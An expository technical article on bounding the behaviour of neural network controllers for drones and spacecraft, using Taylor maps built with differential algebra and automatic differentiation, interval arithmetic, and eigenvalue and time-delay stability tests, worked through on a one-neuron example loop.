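# Differential algebra and automatic differentiation for bounding neural control systems

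## What does it mean to bound the behaviour of a neural controller?

A neural control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a neural network that steers it. Many times a second, the network takes in the plant's state (for a drone, its position, velocity and tilt) and returns a control, such as a thrust or a turning rate. Engineers use networks for this because a few layers of arithmetic can replace an optimisation that would be too slow to run on board. But a network is a formula with hundreds or thousands of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from reading it where the drone will end up.

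Bounding the behaviour of a neural control system means choosing a set of starting states and finding limits that hold for every trajectory from that set, such as a maximum miss distance, a maximum touchdown speed, or a region that no trajectory enters. Automatic differentiation computes exact derivatives of a program, and differential algebra does arithmetic on polynomials instead of numbers. These methods let a computer describe all the trajectories near a known one with a single formula. Whether the formula gives guaranteed limits depends on what can be proved about its error.

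Some notation first. Write x for the state, u for the control and x' for the rate at which the state changes, so that the plant obeys x' = f(x, u). The network is a function N that sets u = N(x). Substituting it into the plant gives the closed loop

x' = f(x, N(x)).

The control is no longer a separate quantity. If f and N are reasonably well behaved, the initial state alone determines the whole future of the system, and a question about the controller becomes a question about a differential equation.

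### Guidance and control networks

Much of the work on drones and spacecraft concerns one type of controller, the guidance and control network, or G&CNET. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018) uses the name for a network that imitates optimal control. To build one, a designer chooses a quantity to minimise, such as energy, fuel or time, and solves the optimal control problem from many starting states. The designer then divides each optimal trajectory into pairs of a state and the optimal control there, and fits a network to the pairs. For a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, with five state variables and two controls, Izzo and colleagues solved the problem from 200,000 random starts and took 59 points from each solution, giving 11.8 million training pairs.

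A G&CNET combines guidance and control, which engineers usually separate. In a conventional design, one program plans a reference path and another steers the vehicle back to it after a disturbance. A G&CNET instead steers the vehicle along a new, nearly optimal path from wherever the disturbance left it. Tracking controllers are normally tested by checking that deviations from the reference die out, but this is the wrong test for a G&CNET, and one has to study the whole set of neighbouring trajectories instead.

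Taylor polynomials are a natural tool for bounding a neural controller's behaviour, but they need derivatives, and a network has only as many as its least smooth activation function. The popular ReLU, max(0, x), has no derivative at zero. Izzo and colleagues therefore used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), in the hidden layers and tanh at the output. For the same reason, *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) uses sine activations in its spacecraft controllers. All three functions have derivatives of every order. Smooth activations seem to have little downside, at least on the quadcopter, where softplus networks trained about as well as ReLU networks.

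### A controller with one neuron

Real controllers are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Take the plant x' = x + u, with a single state variable. Left alone it is unstable, since any deviation from zero grows exponentially. Let the controller be one neuron, u = −2 tanh(x). The closed loop is

x' = x − 2 tanh(x).

An equilibrium is a state where x' = 0, so here x = 2 tanh(x). The solutions are 0 and approximately ±1.915. For x between 0 and 1.915, 2 tanh(x) is larger than x, so x' is negative and the state decreases towards 0. Above 1.915, 2 tanh(x) is smaller than x, so x' is positive and the state moves away ever faster. The formula is odd, so negative states behave symmetrically.

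Every trajectory that starts strictly between −1.915 and 1.915 therefore converges to 0, so this open interval is the region of attraction of 0. Every trajectory that starts beyond those points escapes to infinity because the neuron saturates. Its output never exceeds 2 in magnitude, while the plant's drift grows in proportion to x.

### The flow and the reachable set

The flow is the function φ(t, x₀) that takes a starting state and a time and returns the state at that time. Applying it to a whole set of starting states gives the reachable set. This can mean either the states the system can occupy at one given time or all the states it can pass through over a period, and *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) distinguishes the two. Checking a limit on landing speed calls for the first, while checking that the system avoids a wall calls for the second, because it must avoid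 the wall throughout the period.

Suppose the one-neuron loop can start anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The reachable set at time 4 is roughly the interval from −0.087 to 0.087. The reachable set over the whole period from 0 to 4 is the original interval, because every trajectory shrinks towards 0. Following the two endpoints is enough to find both sets, since trajectories on a line cannot overtake one another. This method fails in two or more dimensions, because the image of a box can rotate, stretch and bend, so its corners no longer determine its extent.

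*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that exact reachable sets are computationally intractable for nonlinear plants under neural control. One instead computes an enclosure, a set proved to contain the exact reachable set. If the enclosure misses an obstacle, every trajectory does too, but if the two overlap, the system may be dangerous or the enclosure may merely be too large, and more work is needed to find out which.

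### What simulation leaves unchecked

Engineers usually test a controller with Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random starting states, simulating each one and counting the failures. Evans and Armellin object that even a very large run leaves the states between its finitely many samples untested. They think this matters more for neural networks than for classical controllers, because researchers have found adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network fail even though they differ almost imperceptibly from ordinary ones.

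The one-neuron loop shows how easily simulations can miss a failure. If an engineer samples starting points uniformly between −1.93 and 1.93, slightly under 0.8 per cent of that range lies outside the region of attraction, so there is a 46 per cent chance that a hundred simulations all converge. Among a thousand simulations, at least one would almost certainly fail to converge. But if a system had five state variables and failed only when all five fell in equally thin margins, the chance of seeing a failure in any one simulation would be about 3 in 100 billion.

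Sampling can still bound the probability of failure. If a thousand independent random starts all succeed, the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that real starts follow the distribution the samples came from. Some requirements are only probabilistic. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) give the example of an asteroid lander that must reach an altitude of 1 km at no more than 15 m/s in at least 95 per cent of scenarios, given a 5 per cent uncertainty in its mass. They acknowledge that Monte Carlo methods can produce the results they present, but object that simulation gives no rigorous answer about a state the network has never met, and that certification may come to require one.

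### Four kinds of claim

Published work on neural controllers uses words such as "safe", "bound" and "guarantee" for results of very different strength. For example, the one-neuron loop, started anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, is within 0.1 of zero at time 4. This statement is true, and one can support it in four ways.

A *sampled result* rests on simulations. It covers the starts that somebody ran, plus a statistical statement about the rest.

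An *estimated bound* comes from a calculation about the whole set, but one step of the calculation is an extrapolation. Izzo and colleagues estimated how far from a quadcopter's planned start their polynomials could be trusted. The formula is a limit as the polynomial order goes to infinity, but they used the ratio of the sixth-order to the seventh-order terms and got about 0.1. Origer and colleagues derive "confidence bounds" for their polynomials from the Cauchy–Hadamard theorem, which applies to infinite series, and they acknowledge that it only approximates the radius of convergence when the series is truncated. Evans and Armellin fit an exponential curve to the sizes of the terms they have computed and use the predicted size of the next term as the error. They call this an upper bound, but it is not guaranteed to be one. The functions x and x + 1000x⁵ have the same fourth-order Taylor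 polynomial at zero, so a curve fitted to its terms gives the same error estimate for both, even though their errors differ. Such estimates take little computation and may well be accurate in practice, but the computed terms are not enough to tell when an estimate is wrong.

A *bound proved for the mathematical model* holds for every start in the set, because each step encloses every possible value. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that takes a box of states and returns a box certified to contain every state one time step later. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats a plant that moves continuously while the controller updates at fixed intervals. At each update, the method encloses the network's output between linear functions. Until the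 next update, it holds the control constant and carries the set of states forward with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a proven error interval. But the solver that Li and colleagues describe can return "unknown", and Zhang and Yap point out that existing validated solvers for differential equations are correct if they halt but are not guaranteed to halt in general.

A *claim about the physical machine* needs a different kind of evidence, showing that the equations cover the hardware. If the true plant were x' = 1.1x + u, 10 per cent more unstable than the model, a trajectory starting at 1.8 would escape even though a correct proof for the model shows that it converges.

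The difference between an estimated bound and a proven one is the easiest to overlook, because both are reported as a number labelled "bound".

### Bounds with and without a time limit

A proved bound may hold only for a limited time. If the one-neuron loop starts at 1.93, its state stays below 2 for the first two units of time, and a rigorous tool could certify this. Shortly afterwards, the state passes 2 and never returns. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only those first two units.

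A finite-time bound may be enough for a landing or a flight through a gate, because the manoeuvre ends. A hovering drone or a power grid keeps operating, so it needs more than a finite-time bound. The term "region of attraction" can mislead here, because it usually means the set of starting states that converge as time goes to infinity. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* defines a "certified region of attraction" as the set of starting states whose enclosures stay inside the safe set for each of K steps and lie inside the goal set at step K. Reaching the goal set at step K does not by itself determine what happens at step K + 1.

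Guarantees without a time limit usually come from checking an inequality over a region of states, without simulating forward in time. The classical method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory. For the one-neuron loop, V = x² works. Its rate of change is 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)), which is negative at every state between −1.915 and 1.915 except 0. The interval from −1.9 to 1.9 is also forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside ever leaves, because x' points inwards at both ends.

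The two kinds of guarantee work well together. If an enclosure shows that every trajectory starting between −1.5 and 1.5 is within 0.1 of zero at time 4, then a Lyapunov argument valid only in that neighbourhood is enough to cover all later times.

### Interval arithmetic

Proving a bound requires arithmetic that keeps every possible value. Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore set out in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, does this by replacing each number with a range. Each operation takes the worst case at both ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. A computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so the result also covers rounding error.

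Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a result for two main reasons. One is the dependency problem. Let I = [1, 2] and compute I − I. Any number minus itself is 0, but interval subtraction gives [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of I as unrelated quantities.

This problem can arise in any feedback loop, because the state appears once in the plant and again in the controller. Suppose we want to use interval arithmetic to prove that x − 2 tanh(x) is negative for all x from 1 to 1.6. The true values run from about −0.523 to −0.243, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.843, 0.077], which includes positive numbers, so the proof fails. If we split the range at 1.3 and bound each half separately, the upper ends become −0.223 and −0.123, and the proof succeeds. Subdivision is the standard remedy, but its well-known weakness is that halving every side of a box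 in n dimensions produces 2ⁿ boxes.

The other source is the wrapping effect, the growth that comes from repeatedly enclosing a rotated or bent set in a simple shape. Zhang and Yap illustrate it with an example of Moore's, the system x' = y, y' = −x, which rotates the plane about the origin. After a turn of 45 degrees, an upright square 0.1 wide stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is wider by a factor of √2. That box becomes the starting set for the next turn, and the process repeats. After eight turns the computed box is 1.6 wide, while the true square is back where it began and still 0.1 wide.

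Interval bounds can grow without limit even when the system is stable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter in which each value is 1.8 times the previous value minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small input. In ordinary arithmetic, the output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic, the width of the output exceeds 300,000 at step 20 and 10³³ at step 100. This happens because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the recursion for the widths has a plus sign in place of the minus sign that damps the filter.

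Tracking the set in coordinates that rotate with it fixes the problem in the rotation example. When Zhang and Yap repeated the example with Lohner's method, which does this, the cover they needed for a fixed accuracy stayed at 85 small boxes throughout the rotation. Bending is harder to handle. In another example, x' = 0 and y' = x², a straight line of starting points from −1 to 1 becomes a parabola by time 1, and any single convex enclosure must include points about 0.6 away from the true set. Small boxes can follow the curve, but the algorithm needed 46,421 of them to stay within 0.02 of it, whereas the polynomial y = x² describes it exactly.

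## How does a computer expand a closed loop into polynomials?

Describing a closed loop's bent reachable sets with polynomials requires a polynomial that approximates the flow near a known trajectory. This polynomial is a Taylor map, and its coefficients are the flow's derivatives with respect to the starting state, divided by factorials. However, the flow of a neural loop rarely has a formula to differentiate. In practice, a program computes it by stepping forward in time and evaluating the network and the plant's equations at every step.

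### Differentiating a program

You can approximate a program's derivative by running it twice with slightly different inputs and dividing the change in output by the change in input. For tanh at 0.8, a step of 0.1 gives 0.523, while the true derivative is 0.559. A smaller step helps at first, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers amplifies rounding error, and the amplification gets worse with every higher derivative.

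Automatic differentiation needs no such step. A program of any length consists of additions, multiplications and standard functions such as tanh, each with a known derivative. The chain rule combines these derivatives one operation at a time, so the result is exact up to rounding.

Take a network with two neurons that reads a position x and a velocity v:

s₁ = x + v, s₂ = x − v, h₁ = tanh(s₁), h₂ = tanh(s₂), u = −2h₁ − h₂.

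Forward mode works from the inputs to the output. Next to each value, the computer stores that value's derivative with respect to one chosen input. At x = 0.6 and v = 0.2, the values and derivatives are as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative in x | Derivative in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |
| s₂ | 0.400 | 1 | −1 |
| h₁ | 0.664 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| h₂ | 0.380 | 0.856 | −0.856 |
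| u | −1.708 | −1.974 | −0.262 |

Each derivative column requires a separate pass through the network. According to *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024), one pass takes about twice the time and memory of a plain evaluation.

In reverse mode, the computer evaluates the network once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the output to find how strongly u depends on each of them. The output u changes by −2 for each unit of h₁ and by −1 for each unit of h₂. Multiplying by the slopes of tanh gives derivatives of −1.118 for s₁ and −0.856 for s₂. Since x enters both sums with a plus sign, the derivative of u with respect to x is −1.118 − 0.856 = −1.974. Since v enters the second sum with a minus sign, the derivative with respect to v is −1.118 + 0.856 = −0.262.

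Reverse mode computes the derivatives of an output with respect to all the inputs in one backward pass, however many inputs there are, but it must store the intermediate values. This suits training, where a single error measure depends on every weight. *DiffSharp* (2015) notes that backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, is a special case of reverse mode. The flow of a closed loop has as many outputs as inputs, and usually only a few of each, so reverse mode loses its advantage. Forward mode is also simpler to extend to higher derivatives.

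### From dual numbers to truncated polynomials

Programmers can build forward mode into arithmetic itself. A dual number a + bε holds a value a and a derivative b, and obeys the rule ε² = 0. Multiplying two of them gives

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε,

and the coefficient of ε is the product rule. The physicist Martin Berz works through an example in *Differential Algebra* (1989): the function x² + 1/x at x = 2. The input is 2 + ε. Its square is 4 + 4ε and its reciprocal is 1/2 − ε/4, so the sum is 9/2 + (15/4)ε. The function's value at 2 is indeed 4.5 and its derivative 3.75, although nobody had to differentiate the formula.

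The rule ε² = 0 throws away everything beyond the first derivative. To keep derivatives up to order k, one throws away only the powers above k. The numbers then become polynomials in δ, the deviation from a reference value, or in several deviations if there are several state variables. Let k = 3. Addition works coefficient by coefficient. Multiplication works as usual, except that the computer drops high powers:

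(1 + δ²)(2δ + δ²) = 2δ + δ² + 2δ³ + δ⁴, which becomes 2δ + δ² + 2δ³.

A network also needs tanh of a polynomial. Write the polynomial as p + q, where p is its constant term and q is the rest, and let T = tanh(p). The Taylor series of tanh gives

tanh(p + q) = T + (1 − T²)q − T(1 − T²)q² − (1/3)(1 − T²)(1 − 3T²)q³ + …

Every term of q contains at least one factor of δ, so q⁴ contains only fourth and higher powers. The series can therefore stop at q³ without losing anything that third-order arithmetic keeps. For the input 0.5 + δ + δ², we have q = δ + δ², q² = δ² + 2δ³ and q³ = δ³ after truncation, and the result is

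0.462 + 0.786δ + 0.423δ² − 0.821δ³.

Softplus and sine work the same way, each with its own derivatives. Feeding polynomials through every layer of a network therefore gives the control as a polynomial in the state deviations.

### From particle accelerators to spacecraft

Berz developed this arithmetic in the late 1980s for particle accelerators. An accelerator physicist wants the map from a particle's position and momentum at the start of a beamline to their values at the end. Earlier programs held a library of Taylor formulas for each type of magnet and combined them with the chain rule. The formulas grew so complicated at higher orders that, as Berz recounts, a fifth-order program had only recently become possible. Berz instead expanded each addition and multiplication separately, so the order became a setting in the program.

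Irwin and Peggs (1989), in *XMAP*, credit Berz with recognising the importance of differential algebras for nonlinear dynamics, and built their own accelerator program on his FORTRAN library. His larger program, COSY INFINITY, came later, and by 1991 its version 4 manual listed accelerators, spectrometers, electron microscopes and glass optics among its uses.

The name "differential algebra" refers to an additional operation that differentiates the stored polynomials and obeys the product rule. Garczynski (1992) pointed out in *Remarks on the Differential Algebraic Approach to Particle Beam Optics* that the resulting structure is equivalent to the already familiar algebra of truncated polynomials. The algebraic theory of differential equations founded by Joseph Ritt and Ellis Kolchin is also called differential algebra, but it is a different subject.

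Like a particle in a beamline, a spacecraft on a planned trajectory stays close to a reference path and obeys smooth equations. In *Applications of Induced Tensor Norms to Guidance Navigation and Control*, Kulik, Orton-Urbina and colleagues (2024) list later uses of differential algebra in propagating uncertainty, determining orbits, filtering noisy measurements and control. Izzo and colleagues applied the method to a quadcopter controlled by a neural network in 2018. The network added little that was new in principle, because a smooth network is a chain of operations that the arithmetic can already handle.

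### Two routes to the derivatives of the flow

A numerical integrator, which advances a differential equation in small time steps, is also a chain of simple operations, so it can run on polynomials. The starting state is x₀ + δ instead of x₀, and after the last step the state is a polynomial in δ, which is the Taylor map. Izzo and colleagues did this for the quadcopter with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg integrator, a standard method that adjusts its own step size. In celestial mechanics, the same technique is called jet transport.

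The other route is to write differential equations for the derivatives themselves. Let Φ be the matrix of first derivatives of the current state with respect to the starting state. Engineers call it the state transition matrix. It starts as the identity and obeys

Φ' = AΦ, with A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x),

where the computer evaluates A along the reference trajectory. The network enters only through its own derivatives ∂N/∂x. Differentiating again gives an equation for the second derivatives Ψ, which Kulik and colleagues write out in components. In short form it is

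Ψ' = AΨ + B(Φ, Φ),

where B contains the second derivatives of the closed loop's right-hand side. These are the variational equations, and one integrates them together with the trajectory. Ψ and its higher-order counterparts are the state transition tensors.

Acciarini, Lloyd and colleagues (2024) note in *Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties* that "jet transport", "state transition tensors" and "differential algebraic expansion of the flow" all refer to the Taylor coefficients of the flow or closely related quantities. The different names can make the literature look more varied than it is.

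### The one-neuron loop to third order

The loop x' = x − 2 tanh(x) is simple enough to expand by hand. Take the equilibrium at 0 as the reference trajectory, so that the deviation δ is the starting state x₀ itself. Since tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + …, the loop to third order is

x' = −x + (2/3)x³.

The loop is odd, so the flow has no even powers, and we can write x(t) = a(t)x₀ + b(t)x₀³. Substituting this and collecting powers of x₀ gives the variational equations

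a' = −a, b' = −b + (2/3)a³,

with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start. The solution for a is e⁻ᵗ. The equation for b is then b' = −b + (2/3)e⁻³ᵗ, whose solution is (1/3)(e⁻ᵗ − e⁻³ᵗ). The Taylor map is therefore

x(t) = e⁻ᵗ x₀ + (1/3)(e⁻ᵗ − e⁻³ᵗ) x₀³.

At t = 1 this is 0.3679x₀ + 0.1060x₀³. The linear term describes exponential decay. The cubic term is positive because the neuron saturates, which weakens its pull on larger deviations and slows their decay.

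Now run an integrator on polynomials instead. The simplest one, Euler's method, adds the step length times the current rate of change. With a step of 0.1, one step turns ax₀ + bx₀³ into

0.9a x₀ + (0.9b + 0.0667a³) x₀³.

Applying Euler's method to the variational equations for a and b gives the same two updates. Gimeno, Jorba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Numerical integration of high-order variational equations of ODEs* that the two routes give identical results for any Runge–Kutta or Taylor method, as long as both use the same method and time step. Apart from rounding, the routes differ only in how much computation they need and how convenient they are.

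### How many coefficients?

The cost depends above all on the number of coefficients. With n state variables, each term of the polynomial is a product of powers of the n deviations, and the exponents add up to at most k. To count the terms, picture k identical tokens in a row. Each token represents one unit of exponent, and leftover tokens go into a spare compartment. It takes n dividers to separate the n + 1 compartments, so there are n + k positions in the row, and choosing which k of them hold tokens fixes the term. Each state component therefore has

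C(n + k, k) = (n + k)! / (n! k!)

coefficients, including the constant. Izzo and colleagues' quadcopter has n = 5, and they went up to order 7, which gives 792. (They state 791, because they leave out the constant.) A more complete quadcopter model with 16 state variables needs 4,845 at order 4 and 245,157 at order 7. There is one polynomial for each state component, so the full map for 16 variables at order 7 has about 3.9 million coefficients.

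A polynomial expansion still needs far fewer numbers than a table of the flow on a grid. In Berz's comparison, a grid with ten points in each of six dimensions has a million points, while a tenth-order polynomial in six variables has 8,008 coefficients.

Multiplying the polynomials takes more work than storing them. The truncated product is the bottleneck of the whole method, according to the documentation of swiftt, a small library for this arithmetic. Multiplying two full polynomials in n variables at order k term by term takes C(2n + k, k) multiplications of numbers, one for each pair of terms that survives truncation. That is 19,448 for five variables at order 7, and about 15 million for 16 variables at the same order.

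Network size matters less than one might expect, because the weights are fixed numbers. They add no variables, and multiplying a polynomial by a weight takes only one multiplication per coefficient. The activation functions require more computation because they need products of polynomials. The quadcopter network in the 2018 Taylor-map example has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Assuming six polynomial products per neuron, a seventh-order expansion takes roughly 35 million multiplications for the hidden activations and 16 million for the weights. Evaluating the same network on ordinary numbers takes about 21,000 multiplications for the weights. The integrator evaluates the network several times per step.

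Many coefficients may be zero, and software can save time by skipping them. *Algorithms for Higher Derivatives in Many Variables* (Berz, 1991) presents algorithms designed for such sparse polynomials. Expanding in fewer variables saves far more time. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (Izzo, Origer and colleagues, 2025) studies four systems with neural components at order 4, including a racing drone with 16 state variables. Izzo and colleagues chose which states and parameters to vary in each case, and the computations typically finished within minutes. For the drone, they varied position and velocity. An expansion in those six variables has 210 coefficients per component, compared with 4,845 for all 16. The drawback is that such a map contains no information about the variables it holds fixed, so it can't show the effect of an error in the drone's initial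 tilt.

### Which route costs less?

COSY INFINITY, DACE and pyaudi compute with truncated polynomials. DACE is a C++ library common in spaceflight research, and pyaudi is the Python interface to a European Space Agency library (Izzo, Biscani and Cowan, 2026, *pyaudi*). heyoka instead integrates the variational equations. General machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX can also differentiate through an integrator (heyoka documentation, *Variational ODEs*).

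Researchers disagree about whether differential algebra or the variational equations require less computation. Kulik and colleagues prefer differential algebra for high orders and describe it as typically more efficient, because the variational equations become more complicated with each order. Acciarini and colleagues cite earlier work by Valli and colleagues that found differential algebra faster by orders of magnitude, but in their own experience with heyoka, the variational equations were as competitive as differential algebra.

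They suspect that the earlier work counted too many equations. Differentiating first in x and then in y gives the same result as the reverse order, so a program needs to integrate only one of the two. Without duplicates, six state variables at order 5 require 2,772 equations, while the earlier work assumed 55,986. The Taylor map has the same number of coefficients, 6 × C(11, 5), so the variational method tracks no more quantities than the polynomial one. This removes much of the case against variational equations, but it does not make them faster, since the running time still depends on how well each program handles its operations.

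Complicated equations are also less of a problem now that software can derive them. According to Izzo, Origer and colleagues, heyoka generates the equations symbolically, reuses repeated subexpressions and compiles the result to machine code. It then advances the solution with a Taylor integrator, which approximates each time step by a high-order polynomial in time. This polynomial is separate from the expansion in the starting state. As *Revisiting high-order Taylor methods for astrodynamics and celestial mechanics* (2021) explains, the integrator finds the polynomial's coefficients by splitting the right-hand side of the equations into elementary operations. Each operation has a formula that builds a higher time derivative from lower ones, so the number of operations needed for the nth derivative grows at most with n². Acciarini and colleagues also value the integrator for its reliable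 detection of events, such as a spacecraft crossing a given altitude, which matters when they want the state at an event instead of at a fixed time.

### What the coefficients leave out

Even with exact coefficients, a Taylor map can predict badly because it drops every term above order k. The resulting error is called the truncation error. Continuing the hand calculation for the one-neuron loop to orders 5 and 7 gives the following predictions at t = 1.

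| Start x₀ | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 7 | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 1.5 | 0.552 | 0.910 | 1.075 | 1.120 | 1.088 |

The third-order map is within 0.4 per cent of the correct value starting from 0.5, but 16 per cent too low starting from 1.5. Order 5 reduces that second error to about 1 per cent, but order 7 raises it to about 3 per cent, so a higher order is not always more accurate at a given point.

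Far enough from the reference trajectory, the map gets even the qualitative behaviour wrong. A trajectory that starts at 2 escapes, but the third-order map puts it at 1.58 at t = 1 and eventually sends it to zero. Raising the order does not help in the long run, because every coefficient decays like e⁻ᵗ, so a map of any fixed order predicts that every trajectory eventually converges to zero. The derivatives are correct at the reference trajectory, but bounding derivatives over a whole region requires a separate calculation.

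Researchers often check the truncation error by simulation. Izzo, Origer and colleagues compared their expansions with Monte Carlo runs of the full equations and found the expansions accurate enough for their results, but they acknowledge that proving accuracy with full rigor is still an open challenge in general. Taylor models could provide such a proof, though Acciarini and colleagues warn that the error intervals these models produce may not be tight.

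The integrator also adds error. For the one-neuron loop, ten Euler steps of 0.1 give 0.3487x₀ + 0.1194x₀³, so the linear coefficient is about 5 per cent too low and the cubic coefficient about 13 per cent too high. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with the same step gives the linear coefficient to within a millionth. An adaptive integrator that checks the error only on the reference trajectory can still choose steps that are too long for the higher coefficients. In this example the reference trajectory stays at zero, where every step length gives an exact answer, so the integrator would not shorten its steps. Gimeno and colleagues show how to base the step size on error estimates for the derivatives as well.

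Rounding is usually the smallest of these errors, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not bound it. Wittig and Berz (2009), in *Computation of high-order maps to multiple machine precision*, tested its effect on maps for uniform bending magnets, where they knew the exact answer. They computed the maps with extra digits and compared the coefficients with COSY's ordinary ones. This kind of test measures the rounding error only in the cases it covers, so proving a bound requires interval arithmetic.

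## What do derivatives show about stability near a target and along one manoeuvre?

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou seem to have been the first to apply these tools to neural guidance. They posted *On the stability analysis of optimal state feedbacks* in December 2018, revised it the following April, and published it in a journal in 2021. They asked two questions, and the answers differ greatly in strength. The first was whether a quadcopter that has reached its target stays there, which takes only first derivatives to answer. The second was what happens to a quadcopter that starts slightly off a planned manoeuvre, for which they used derivatives up to order 7.

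### The eigenvalue test

Suppose the closed loop has an equilibrium, such as a hover, and let δ be a small deviation from it. To first order, δ' = Aδ, where

A = F + GK.

This is the matrix from the variational equations, where F is the plant's own derivatives ∂f/∂x, G is ∂f/∂u and K is the network's gradient ∂N/∂x. The matrix is constant at an equilibrium. The quadcopter has five states (two positions, two velocities and a tilt angle) and two controls, so K has ten entries.

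The linear equation has a solution proportional to e^(λt) for each eigenvalue λ of A, that is, each root of det(λI − A) = 0. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges to it. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium move away from it. If the largest real part is exactly zero, first derivatives do not determine whether the equilibrium is stable. This test is Lyapunov's indirect method. *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks* (Markolf and Stursberg, 2021) applies it to neural controllers with limits on the input.

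In the one-neuron loop, F = 1, G = 1 and K = −2 at zero, so the eigenvalue is −1 and the equilibrium is stable. At 1.915 the neuron is almost saturated and its slope is −0.166, so the eigenvalue is 0.834 and the equilibrium is unstable.

The sideways motion of a quadcopter near hover is almost as simple. Ignoring drag, a small tilt θ accelerates the vehicle sideways at gθ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose that near hover the network sets the turning rate to −k₁y − k₂v − k₃θ, where y is the sideways position and v the sideways velocity. The eigenvalues are then the roots of

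λ³ + k₃λ² + gk₂λ + gk₁ = 0.

If the k's are all zero, so are the roots. The plant therefore contributes no stability, and any stability must come from the network's slopes. The roots have negative real parts exactly when all three k's are positive and k₂k₃ is greater than k₁.

A trained network only approximates the optimal control, so the loop it controls usually comes to rest slightly off target. If the neuron's output were too high by 0.01, the one-neuron loop would settle near 0.01 instead of 0. The analyst therefore has to solve f(x, N(x)) = 0 for the actual equilibrium and evaluate the derivatives there.

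### How much delay can the loop tolerate?

A real controller acts on old information, because sensors, state estimation and the network all take time. If the total delay is τ, the control is u(t) = N(x(t − τ)). The plant still responds to the current state, so the delay affects only the network term:

δ'(t) = Fδ(t) + GKδ(t − τ).

Trying a solution proportional to e^(λt) gives the characteristic equation

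det(λI − F − GKe^(−λτ)) = 0.

Because of the exponential, this equation generally has infinitely many roots. At zero delay it reduces to the ordinary eigenvalue test. As τ increases, the roots move, and the loop loses stability when one of them reaches the imaginary axis. The delay at which this first happens is the critical delay.

For the one-neuron loop, the equation is λ = 1 − 2e^(−λτ). Substituting λ = iω for a root on the imaginary axis and separating the real and imaginary parts gives cos(ωτ) = 1/2 and ω = 2 sin(ωτ), so ωτ = π/3, ω = √3, and the critical delay is 0.605 time units.

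A faster controller often tolerates less delay. For the quadcopter's sideways motion, choosing the k's so that all three eigenvalues are −3 per second gives a critical delay of 0.136 s. Moving the eigenvalues to −6 per second makes deviations die out twice as fast but halves the critical delay to 0.068 s.

With five states and two controls, the equation has no such convenient solution. Izzo and colleagues obtained a starting guess from a fifth-order Padé approximation, which replaces the exponential with a ratio of polynomials, and then solved the exact equation numerically. This is a sensible way to find a critical delay, but it does not prove that no other root reaches the axis at a smaller delay.

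### Twenty-seven networks at hover

Izzo and colleagues trained 27 networks on their 200,000 optimal trajectories. The networks had one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 units, and from 402 to about 323,000 parameters. All 27 were linearly stable at hover.

Their critical delays varied much more. The three networks with one hidden layer could tolerate delays of 0.134 to 0.140 s, while the deeper ones could tolerate only 0.022 to 0.091 s. At 100 control updates per second, 0.022 s is about two updates, which leaves little room for a slow sensor.

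A network's accuracy in imitating the optimal control did not predict these margins. This is less strange than it sounds, because training compares the network's outputs with the optimal ones, whereas stability depends on its slopes. Suppose a badly trained version of the single neuron returns

u = −2 tanh(x) − 0.01 sin(200x).

Subtracting a small sine term from the controller changes its output by at most 0.01, but changes its slope at zero from −2 to −4, which reduces the critical delay from 0.605 to 0.340. Adding the term instead makes the slope zero and the eigenvalue +1, so the equilibrium is unstable. The error measure used in training would barely distinguish the three controllers.

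This may have happened in the deeper networks, since more layers let a function bend more sharply between training points, but the critical delays alone cannot confirm it. Either way, a designer choosing between networks should compute the margins for each, because the one with the smallest training error could have a poor delay margin. Computing them takes little work once the derivatives are available.

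The example also shows how local the eigenvalue test is. With the sine term added, the loop is unstable at zero, but a trajectory that leaves zero settles about 0.0095 away, an offset an engineer might never notice or care about.

### How large is the stable region?

Stable eigenvalues prove that a region of attraction exists, but not how large it is. Consider

x' = −x + cx³,

where c is a positive constant. The eigenvalue at zero is −1 for every c, yet trajectories converge to zero only if they start within 1/√c of it. For c = 1 this distance is 1. For c = 10,000 it is 0.01. The eigenvalue test cannot tell the two systems apart, because c multiplies a term that the first derivative ignores.

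The hover result proves local stability in the model, but its practical value depends on how far a quadcopter can be displaced from the target and still recover, which the calculation does not show. Among the 27 quadcopters, the test would not distinguish one that recovers only from displacements under a millimetre from one that recovers from ten metres. Nothing in the study suggests that the regions of recovery are so small, and the networks learned from trajectories that start far from the target, but this evidence comes from training and simulation rather than from the eigenvalues.

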